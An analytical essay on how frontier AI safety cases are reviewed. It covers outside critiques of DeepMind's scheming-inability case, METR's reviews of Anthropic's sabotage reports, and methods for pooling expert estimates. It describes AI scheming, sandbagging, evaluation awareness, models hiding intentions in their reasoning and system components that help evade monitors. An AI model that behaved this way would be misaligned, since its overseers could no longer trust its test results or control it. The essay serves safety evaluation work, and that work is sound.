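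Authors can also find problems in their own systems. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes how he and his colleagues at Anthropic spent about six months assessing the company's Claude Opus 4 model. They found that a problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, mattered to two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe they were studying. They had also planned separate arguments about the model's capabilities, its intentions and the company's controls, but dropped that plan when none was strong enough by itself. Still, they found the file-permissions problem by following routes they had already thought of, whereas Leveson is concerned with the routes that never enter the document.

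### Putting the system on trial

Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a risk case to accompany the safety case. Evaluators would read both, hear several rounds of argument, partly in person, and then decide, "essentially putting AI systems 'on trial'". They base this process on the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, in which outside experts discuss a product and take a formal vote. The public can often take part in these committees' meetings, and discussions that reveal no trade secrets go on the public record. Clymer and colleagues also suggest that regulators pay for competent red teams, so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

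An expert hired to write a risk case is in one sense an assigned critic, so readers may discount the criticism. Putting it in writing probably helps, because readers can check a documented objection without knowing what its author believes. A prosecutor can usually compel people to hand over evidence, but outside experts may have only what the developer chooses to publish. That limited the most detailed public attempt to write a risk case.

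### Six reviewers and DeepMind's argument

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. Before they began, DeepMind explained what it meant by the main claim, and near the end it had a chance to comment on a draft. Following Leveson's advice, the reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy.

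They spent the first week or so learning the method. Each then read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. After that they followed a set of structured steps:

- They checked what the case covered and which decision it was meant to support.
- They drew a model of the system and listed ways in which it could cause severe harm.
- They searched the argument for defeaters. Two members took one branch each and then criticised each other's work.
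- They looked for counter-examples and weighed the evidence from DeepMind's tests.
- They wrote three counter-cases.

When the reviewers checked the scope of the safety case, they found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". They had to define it themselves as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether Google had relied on the document when it decided to release Gemini 2.5 or had intended it only as research.

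Barrett and colleagues modelled the system as eleven components, including memory, tools, safety monitors and the people who approve the work. DeepMind had tested only one of them, the language model. Barrett and colleagues argue that the other components could supply some of the abilities the language model lacks. Stored notes and instructions can tell it about its surroundings, and the software that runs it can link many harmless-looking actions into a harmful sequence. A language model that fails a stealth test when tested on its own might therefore need less stealth when used as part of the system.

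The reviewers challenged the first premise directly by citing two software accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of about $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, an erroneous software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a change made through a privileged channel, so the damage did not require expert stealth.

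CrowdStrike is a better counter-example than Knight Capital, whose loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both events were accidents, and an engineer trying to cause one on purpose might behave in ways that colleagues would notice. But DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary oversight *cannot* cause severe harm, and had supported this mainly with a short comparison to human employees. One large accident is enough to cast doubt on a claim that strong, at least under the reviewers' definition of severe harm. DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harm as an incident that could "significantly harm humanity", and even CrowdStrike might not meet that description.

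To weigh the test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely those results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. In an invented example, a model without stealth fails the tests 95% of the time. If a stealthy model would fail them only 5% of the time, a failure is strong evidence for the claim, favouring it by 19 to 1. But if a stealthy model would fail 60% of the time, because it hides its ability or because the tests do not resemble real work, the ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1. Barrett and colleagues published no figures of their own, because they thought these would be highly subjective and the tests overlapped too much to count separately. They judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on these particular tasks, and only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in use. The two members who did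 this work found the exercise valuable but did not find its outputs directly useful.

One of the three counter-cases argued that DeepMind's tests could not show that the abilities were absent, partly because nobody had ruled out sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. Another criticised the reliance on human oversight, because AI systems can produce more work than people can check and tired reviewers start to ignore alerts. The third argued that testing a product is never enough for a decision this serious, and that a developer must also show that its working practices and organisation are sound, as aircraft and medical device makers do.

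### What the structured steps added

At the end of the project, Barrett and colleagues went back to the notes from their first reading. Taken together, the six sets of notes already contained many of the concerns they later developed. It was also clear by then that the safety case was incomplete. Team members with more experience of AI, model testing and safety engineering had spotted more of the problems right away.

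The structured steps therefore helped the reviewers develop their doubts more than find new ones. A reader can suspect on the first day that oversight of employees is a poor guide to oversight of AI, but a developer can ignore a suspicion more easily than a named incident that contradicts the developer's premise. Drawing the system also let the reviewers say exactly how much of it DeepMind had tested.

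Some early doubts got lost along the way. The reviewers found four significant points in their first notes that nobody had taken further in six weeks of structured work:

- DeepMind's case dealt with whether the model *could* scheme and said little about whether it was inclined to.
- It treated scheming as an ability that a model either has or lacks, although a model might have it in part.
- A model would not need stealth if nobody was monitoring it effectively.
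- The authors called their argument one about inability, but their discussion of human oversight suggested that they were relying on controls.

Omitting the last of these mattered because it affects what kind of evidence the case needs. A team could prevent such omissions by entering every doubt from the first reading in its list of defeaters and recording how it dealt with each.

The first reading might have been enough for a yes-or-no verdict on the safety case. Barrett and colleagues say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case quickly, on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing information before going further. The later work would be more useful to a developer that wanted to repair its argument.

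This comparison has no proper control group, because the same six people did both stages. Some of what they added in the second stage may have come from the extra time rather than the method. A fairer test would give a second team the same six weeks and no required steps. The first reading was also better than ordinary unstructured review, because the reviewers had just studied safety cases, worked alone and wrote their doubts down. A group that talked freely, like the students in the hidden-profile experiments, might have kept fewer of those doubts.

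No outcome can show whether the review was right, either. The reviewers criticized DeepMind for not establishing its conclusion, and that criticism could be correct even if Gemini 2.5 Pro never harms anyone. Some of the missing material, such as a formal list of hazards, may exist inside Google. The reviewers described their work as only a first response in what could have been a longer exchange.

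### Reviews with access to the company

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's cases with much better access. Anthropic calls these documents "risk reports". The first, published in October 2025, concerned sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning harmful actions the model might take of its own accord and that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) described both the report and its reviews as a pilot. The model was not capable enough for company policy to require such a case, so no release depended on the result.

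There were two reviews. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote one for Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team. According to Bowman, this team had all the information available to the people who wrote the report, checked their facts and independently redid much of the analysis. It objected to some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. An internal team like this can see almost everything, but its members work for the company whose product they are judging.

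METR wrote the other review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its staff could see unredacted drafts, sample data from alignment tests, a draft of the internal review and written answers to their questions. They also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that the company had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide them. Anthropic at first replied that training pressure on the reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, which nobody could have discovered from the published text. It then revised parts of the report.

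METR had to take other answers on trust. It asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the model.

In 2026 METR reviewed two more cases, both about Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the same kind of risk as the pilot. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that a model could do scientific research without people. METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, and only a critical one would have led it to reject the main conclusion.

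| Case | METR's view of the conclusion | Main objections | Change after Anthropic's replies and revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, sabotage | Agreed | The model might hide bad aims without reasoning about them in writing | 17 minor and 6 significant issues became 9 and 3 |
| Opus 4.6, sabotage | Agreed | Alignment tests might not catch misbehaviour; little evidence on the limits of the model's abilities | 6 minor and 2 significant issues removed |
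| Opus 4.6, automated research | Agreed, relying on outside evidence | A small staff survey carried too much weight | 1 minor and 1 significant issue removed, in anticipation of revisions |

Direct contact with Anthropic let METR settle some objections that reviewers without such access would have had to leave unresolved. For example, METR complained that Anthropic had not reported whether Opus 4.6 reasons openly about cheating on impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that the model generally does, and METR dropped the point. Anthropic also disclosed privately that an experiment on hidden side tasks had flaws and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere in the report.

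The biggest disagreement about sabotage was about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If Opus 4.6 can tell a test from real work, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more.

The staff survey is a rare documented case of an official summary reporting less dissent than staff had initially expressed. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three said this was likely and two thought it was already possible. After contacting those five, the company concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed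 the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question as intended. It also objected that the lowest probability option was "<50%", so an employee who saw a 40% chance would give the same answer as one who saw no chance.

METR had no particular reason to think that the follow-up messages put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. But Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, so it never asked people to reconsider if they had misread the question in a way that made the risk seem lower. Contacting all 16, or nobody, would have avoided this bias.

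In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research since its release. Its confidence about sabotage also depended partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. Anthropic had neither kind of evidence from public use when it decided to release Opus 4.6. These reviews came too late to inform the decision they examined, though they may improve the next one.

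These reviews were also not fully independent. In 2026 Anthropic could veto publication, a power METR wants removed from future reviews. There is no sign that Anthropic used it, and METR reports rewording only one minor point, about training, to protect confidential information. METR also received drafts of the internal team's review while doing its own, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between reviewers who had not seen each other's work. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders judge certain matters, such as the routes to harm and the weakest parts of the argument, before reading the developer's view of them.

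Outside review of these reports is not yet routine. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 report but had not. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, instead of reviewing a developer's written case.

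### If a risk case can always be written

A competent team can write a risk case against almost any system. The third counter-case against DeepMind, that a developer must provide evidence about its practices as well as its product, would apply to any model whose developer had published only test results. If experts would write a risk case whether or not a system was dangerous, readers learn nothing about the danger from the existence of one.

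Required replies make the exchange more informative because some objections are easier to answer when a system is safe. Suppose a developer can answer a certain objection with good evidence 80% of the time if the model is safe and 20% of the time if it is dangerous. The objection is then four times as likely to go unanswered if the model is dangerous. For one of the ten reviewers who began at 2%, the odds of danger start at 2 to 98. An unanswered objection raises them to 8 to 98, or about 7.5%, which is above the company's 5% limit. A good answer lowers them to 0.5 to 98, or about 0.5%. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate why evaluators should pay more attention to which objections remain unanswered than to the length of the risk case.

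A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a remaining objection succeeds if it raises a serious doubt that the developer cannot remove. If critics instead had to prove the system dangerous, a developer could win by publishing very little. Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method that requires that "no credible doubts remain that could change the conclusion", which excludes far-fetched and trivial doubts. The developer can answer a credible, significant doubt by changing the system, narrowing the claim or producing evidence. It can also accept the doubt as a remaining risk, but then it has to estimate the size of that risk and explain why it is acceptable.

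This works only if there is a standard to meet. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as an argument that the chance of catastrophe is below a set limit, such as 0.1%. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic chose the name "risk report" partly because it was not claiming to have reached any level fixed in advance. That is candid, but it leaves no agreed point at which objections are strong enough to prevail. METR could call the evidence on automated research inadequate without any automatic consequence for the model.

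A standard can also be too strict to be useful. According to the first counter-case against DeepMind, tests of a model's outward behaviour cannot, on their own, justify a decision with such high stakes. An evaluator who accepts this will reject every case built only on such tests, however safe the model. That may be the right policy for a sufficiently dangerous technology, but it wrongly blocks many systems in order to stop unsafe ones, and no risk case about a particular model can show whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

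Answering objections also takes time, usually more than raising them. Barrett and colleagues needed four person-months for a single round, and a developer facing a hundred objections of uneven quality might answer the easy ones and run out of time for the rest. Evaluators can reduce this risk by requiring critics to state which step of the safety case each objection would invalidate and what evidence would answer it, and by making the developer reply to the most serious objections first.

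## Collecting private estimates before discussion

Writing a risk case takes months and requires someone who is already willing to object. A private estimate takes much less effort. Each reviewer writes down a probability and a reason before hearing anyone else's, so a reviewer with doubts can record them without having to contradict a colleague.

### Why the order matters

Averaging several people's estimates helps because their errors partly cancel out, but shared errors do not cancel. If *n* people make errors of similar size, and the errors of any two people have correlation *ρ*, the average is about as accurate as the average of

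*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. Twelve reviewers with unrelated errors count as twelve. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they count as 12 / 6.5, or fewer than two. When the first reviewer says "2%" aloud, the others tend to adjust towards that figure, and any mistake in it spreads to their estimates too.

When reviewers write down their estimates before discussion, the chair can also see who disagrees. A company needs to know this before it can put a real dissenter on the panel. However, privacy does not make reviewers fully independent. If they have all read the same optimistic summary, they will repeat its mistakes even without speaking to one another.

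### Four procedures

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem as a way for project teams to find weaknesses in a plan. It works as follows:

1. Everyone reads the plan.
2. The chair tells the group to imagine that the plan has failed. For a release, this might be: "It is 90 days after launch, and the model has caused a serious incident."
3. Each person spends a few minutes alone, writing down reasons for the failure.
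4. Everyone reads their reasons aloud while someone records them. Nobody objects or argues at this stage.
5. The group clarifies the reasons, puts similar ones together and decides what to change.

Participants in a premortem write their reasons for the failure privately but then read them to the group. The Uncertainty Project notes that a team can collect the reasons through a survey instead, which could also hide who wrote what. Unusual reasons go on the list with the rest, and nobody looks disloyal for explaining the failure because everyone has to. But the group may do nothing about a reason after listing it. A premortem also produces no probability unless the team adds a round of estimates.

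Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed the nominal group technique around 1970. Members sit together but begin by writing ideas in silence. The chair then goes round the table, taking one idea from each person at a time, until all the ideas are on a shared list. Members discuss the items to clarify them, then rank them privately, and the chair adds up the rankings. Members know who proposed each idea but not how the others ranked it.

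An unusual concern is sure to reach the list but can easily lose the vote. Suppose each of the twelve reviewers gives five points to their most serious concern, four to the next, and so on down to one. If the two worried reviewers rank the alarming logs first and the other ten leave them out of their top five, the logs score 10 points, fewer than the 12 points for a minor concern that all twelve rank fifth.

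Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps participants apart throughout. Each sends an estimate and reasons to a facilitator, who returns an anonymous summary of the group's answers. People with unusually high or low estimates explain why they differ. Everyone then revises, and the rounds continue until the estimates settle or the facilitator stops. People with outlying estimates can make their case, but they also see in every round how far they are from everyone else. If the two worried reviewers move from 30% to 5% and nobody has produced a new fact about the logs, they may have given in to the majority.

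The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines private estimates with a real conversation. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, sets out these steps:

1. A facilitator recruits a diverse group.
2. Each person investigates the question alone and gives a private, anonymous estimate.
3. The facilitator combines the estimates and gives each person feedback.
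4. The group holds a facilitated discussion.
5. Each person gives a second anonymous estimate.
6. The facilitator aggregates the second set mathematically.

The reviewers don't have to agree at the end. The two worried reviewers can explain the logs, hear the argument that the test set-up was faulty, and still write down 30%.

| Procedure | What stays private or anonymous | What happens to an outlying answer |
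|---|---|---|
| Premortem | The writing; authorship too if the team uses a survey | It joins the list, with no weight attached |
| Nominal group technique | The rankings | It joins the list but can lose the vote |
| Delphi | Who gave each estimate and reason, in every round | Its author explains it, then faces pressure to converge |
| IDEA | Both sets of estimates | The group discusses it, and its author can keep it |

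In both Delphi and IDEA, people who learn their colleagues' preferences first may pay less attention to the facts, a risk that the hidden-profile experiments revealed. A facilitator could cause this by circulating only a median. Circulating the reasons and underlying evidence before the numbers would be safer.

### Evidence on premortems and IDEA

The usual evidence for premortems is a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. In *The premortem*, Collins quotes the popular version of their result, that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify the reasons for it by 30%. This overstates what the experiments showed. They compared how people explained outcomes they took to be certain with how they explained outcomes that might or might not happen, but did not check whether the explanations were right. A longer list of reasons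 may contain the true cause of a future incident, but the experiments could not test that.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins ran a more direct test in 2010. As Collins describes it, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during the H1N1 flu outbreak under one of five conditions. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group.

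Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident to begin with, and the experiment had no record of how well the plan worked. The recovery in confidence could also mislead a release review, because reviewers who have listed dangers and remedies may feel that they have dealt with the problem before anyone has tested any of the remedies.

*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) is a field study of ten teams, with 68 members in total, during a year-long project. On average, each team named 17.8 separate reasons their project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent those failures. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, yet few teams simplified their designs.

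EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. It concluded that the technique had greatly improved the teams' ability to identify risks. However, EFCOG already favoured premortems when it reviewed them, and the number of risks a team identifies does not show how many accidents it prevented.

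*Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) tested IDEA against real outcomes. Participants predicted geopolitical events, discussed their reasoning, and then made a second private estimate. The pooled second estimates performed well against both an equally weighted average and a prediction market.

*Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* found that, for estimates of geopolitical events, discussion after the private first round modestly reduced participants' independence but improved group accuracy enough to make up for it. The protocol can also run remotely. In one application, 76 people with varying expertise were randomly divided into eight groups and estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef.

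This evidence is better than the evidence for premortems because the forecasts could be proved wrong. But geopolitical forecasters usually work from public news, whereas the worrying evidence in a release review may be in files that only two people have opened. Forecasters also don't usually have an employer who prefers a particular answer.

### Three ways to combine the same twelve numbers

At the end of any of these procedures except the premortem, someone has to combine the answers. In the running example, ten reviewers say 2% and two say 30%, which gives a median of 2% and a mean of 6.7%. Another common method averages the log-odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), so 2% becomes 1 to 49 and 30% becomes 3 to 7. Taking natural logarithms and averaging gives

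(10 × ln(1/49) + 2 × ln(3/7)) / 12 ≈ −3.38,

which converts back to a probability of about 3.3%. With its 5% limit, the company would therefore release the model if it used the log-odds average, as it would with the median.

The formulas respond differently to extreme answers. Suppose one of the ten reviewers changes 2% to 0.01%. The median stays at 2% and the mean falls only to 6.5%, but the log-odds average drops from 3.3% to 2.1%. A single answer of zero would make the log-odds average impossible to calculate. This sensitivity is useful when a reviewer has an excellent reason to be nearly certain, but it also lets a reviewer who wants a release pull the estimate down. The mean has the opposite weakness, because a reviewer who wants to stop the release can raise it a lot by answering 100%.

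A company should therefore choose its formula before it sees the estimates, or people will argue for whichever one gives the answer they want. It should also send the decision-maker more than the pooled figure. A useful report on the example would be: "Ten reviewers estimated 2% and two estimated 30%. The two higher estimates rest on logs that the other ten reviewers have not read. The ten assume a fault in the test set-up, which engineers could check by repairing it and repeating the test." An executive who reads this can order the repeat test, but one who sees only the pooled 3.3% would have no reason to investigate, because it is below the limit.

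Reporting reasons makes anonymity harder to keep. In a group of twelve, anyone who cites a particular log has probably identified themselves. A facilitator can withhold names and paraphrase the reasons, but the company also has to make sure nobody suffers for giving one.

### The answer that is more popular than people expect

A vote gives no extra weight to a minority that knows something the majority does not. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence does not reliably solve this, because people who are wrong are often just as confident. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking people to give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. The winning answer is the one that is more common than people predicted.

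The standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicts on average, so the method selects it, correctly. When the question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, the majority correctly says yes, and the method selects that answer.

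To apply it to the running example, the chair could ask: "Given the current evidence, is the chance of a serious incident above 5%?" Two reviewers say yes, which is 16.7% of the group. Suppose the other ten, who have not heard about the logs, each predict that 5% of reviewers will say yes. The two who have read the logs know that few colleagues have, and predict 20%. The average prediction is

(10 × 5% + 2 × 20%) / 12 = 7.5%.

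"Yes" is more common than predicted, so it wins even though ten of the twelve reviewers said no.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions for which they also recorded confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted voting. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant. Compared with majority voting, the method reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted near-even splits and there was little for the method to correct.

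The art questions are the most relevant to safety. Art professionals know that expensive works are rare, so each of them leans towards a low price, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of the panel had only a 10% chance of doing so. The new method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. Reviewers who know that most releases pass without a serious incident may similarly lean towards judging a release safe.

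The method can also fail. The theory guarantees only the best answer given the evidence people have, and that evidence may mislead all of them. If the alarming logs did come from a faulty test set-up, the two reviewers' answer would still win. Their answer also wins only if the group underestimates how many people will say yes. If the two had already complained to everyone, the ten might predict that 20% of the group would say yes. The actual share would be lower, so "no" would win, even though the logs and the votes were unchanged. That result is reasonable if colleagues considered the complaint properly, but not if they merely got used to it.

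Small panels are a further problem. If one reviewer in twelve said yes and predicted that 20% would say yes, while the other eleven said no and predicted 5%, the average prediction would be 6.25% and the actual share 8.3%. Yes would then be the surprisingly popular answer, so one eccentric reviewer could overturn eleven colleagues. Prelec and colleagues report good but imperfect results with small samples in simulations, but the simulations assumed that people answered on the basis of real evidence. A review panel would do better to treat a surprisingly popular answer as a reason to examine the minority's evidence before deciding.

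### Paying for honest answers when nobody knows the truth

The prediction question also gives people a way to cheat, since a reviewer who wants "yes" to win can predict that almost nobody will choose it. Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, is a payment rule designed to discourage this. It adds two scores:

- a score for how accurately a person predicted the group's answers
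- a score for the person's own answer, equal to the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share

In the example, answering "yes" earns ln(16.7 / 7.5), or about 0.8, and answering "no" earns ln(83.3 / 92.5), or about −0.1. (The full rule uses a geometric average of the predictions, which changes these numbers slightly.) Calculating the payments doesn't require knowing whether the model is dangerous, so the rule works even if the company withholds the model and never finds out.

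Reviewers do best by answering honestly because people treat their own view as evidence of what others think. A reviewer who has read the logs and become worried will expect more colleagues to be worried than someone who hasn't read them would. To that reviewer, "yes" therefore seems the answer most likely to be more common than the group predicts. A reviewer who thinks the model is safe has the same reason to say "no".

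The theory assumes that people start from the same background information, that others answer honestly and that the group is large. In a group of twelve, one person's answer changes the actual share by more than eight percentage points. Reviewers who agree in advance on what to say can profit without being honest, which is also a problem for self-resolving markets.

### Asking staff whether a model crosses a threshold

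AI companies have begun to rely on their employees' estimates because the companies' tests have become too easy for their models. Anthropic included a staff survey in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks). Later that year it ran further surveys for the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* and the Opus 4.5 card. Critics understood the test for Opus 4.5 as a majority rule. Under that rule, even if a quarter of the staff believed a model could do a junior researcher's job, the company could still place it below the capability threshold, the level of ability at which it has promised stronger safeguards.

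For Claude Opus 4.6, the threshold was "the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher". Anthropic wrote in the February 2026 card that the model had roughly reached the scores previously used to rule this out, so it relied mainly on general impressions and on the survey of 16 employees described earlier. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold with current or near-future tools, but that some thought it would with sufficiently powerful tools.

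Anthropic followed up only with the five respondents whose first answers implied more risk. In Delphi terms, the first round was private, and in the second only people on one side had to explain their answers, this time under their own names. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure when a company's employees assess its own model.

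METR also criticised the survey's wording. The title named the safety level at issue, and the introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The label on the most important table referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could encourage people to understate what the model could do. It also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on productivity, based on its own trials with software developers. It recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and either an answer option below 1% or a free choice of percentage.

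Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, without questioning any of them further. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic wrote that it suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents. It had dropped the one-sided follow-up but still assumed that discussion would lower the estimates, although a conversation could also have shown that some of the other 13 had underestimated the model.

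Anthropic concluded that the survey was consistent with Mythos Preview falling short of the threshold. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, objected that this is the wrong test, and a commenter clarified that the company should ask whether the answers rule out the model having crossed the threshold. They do not, since a few people might well notice such an ability before their colleagues do. The survey did not decide the matter. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for its safety policy, made a qualitative judgement from conversations with employees and from watching how research was going.

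### Delphi for the steps of a safety case

A safety case can also use a separate estimate for each of its claims. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using a Delphi panel made up only of language models. They ran 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and gave them 40 expert roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability, saw a summary of the other answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. The process stopped early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed least.

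The researchers tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. On these questions, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters. Its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. It also gave less extreme probabilities, and a cautious forecaster can be well calibrated without being good at telling which events will happen. The copies tended to be wrong on questions where they disagreed more, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). If the pattern is real, it is another reason to report the spread.

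Barrett and colleagues then had the panel estimate the chance that particular defeaters would stand against a published outline of a safety case about cyberattacks. The panel gave a 67% chance to the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down, and 19% to the objection that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the estimate for each defeater varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

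That consistency shows the procedure is repeatable, but it doesn't show the results are accurate. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and make many of the same mistakes, so calling one an economist and another a policy analyst does not make their errors independent. The weighting also favours copies that stick to their first answer, whether or not they have a good reason to. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining models with human experts, who could add knowledge the model lacks.

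Their calculations also show how much confidence a safety case requires. For a small part of the argument with seven components, all of which had to hold, a reader would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component to be 95% confident in the conclusion (0.993<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.95). At 98% each, confidence in the conclusion falls to 87%. A survey whose lowest option is "<50%" cannot distinguish between 98% and 99.3%, and even a reviewer free to write any number may struggle to say which is right.

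## Adversarial collaboration between people who disagree about AI risk

A company that collects private estimates learns that its reviewers disagree, but not what evidence would bring them closer to agreement. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views agree in advance on questions or tests that would distinguish between those views. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute.

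Daniel Kahneman popularised adversarial collaboration around 2000, using it in disputes with fellow psychologists about regret and about errors in judging probability. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, two researchers on goal setting, had already designed experiments together to address a dispute in 1988. The usual alternative in science is for a critic to publish a paper attacking a finding and for its author to publish a reply.

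In an adversarial collaboration, each side has to describe the other's position fairly and commit to what a result would mean before anyone has seen it, rather than picking the evidence that suits it, as happens in a debate. A neutral arbiter often settles arguments about the study's design. Unlike members of a Delphi panel, the participants face no pressure to settle on one number.

### The 2022 tournament and its sequel

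The largest trial of adversarial collaboration on AI risk grew out of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of predicting world events, and rewarded them for sharing persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group changed the other's views much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for concern.

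The institute tested that suspicion in April and May 2023 with a smaller and more intensive project. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, released the results as a report in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published the work in December 2025. They recruited 22 people:

- The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well.
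- The concerned group had eleven AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. The organisers expected each of them to give a figure above 10%. They started from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the participants argued on a forum and met in pairs, one from each group, for video calls every two weeks. On each call they had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. They and the staff came up with about 250 ideas. The staff turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four questions for forecasts of about an hour.

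| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast, start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast, end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean forecast, start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean forecast, end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

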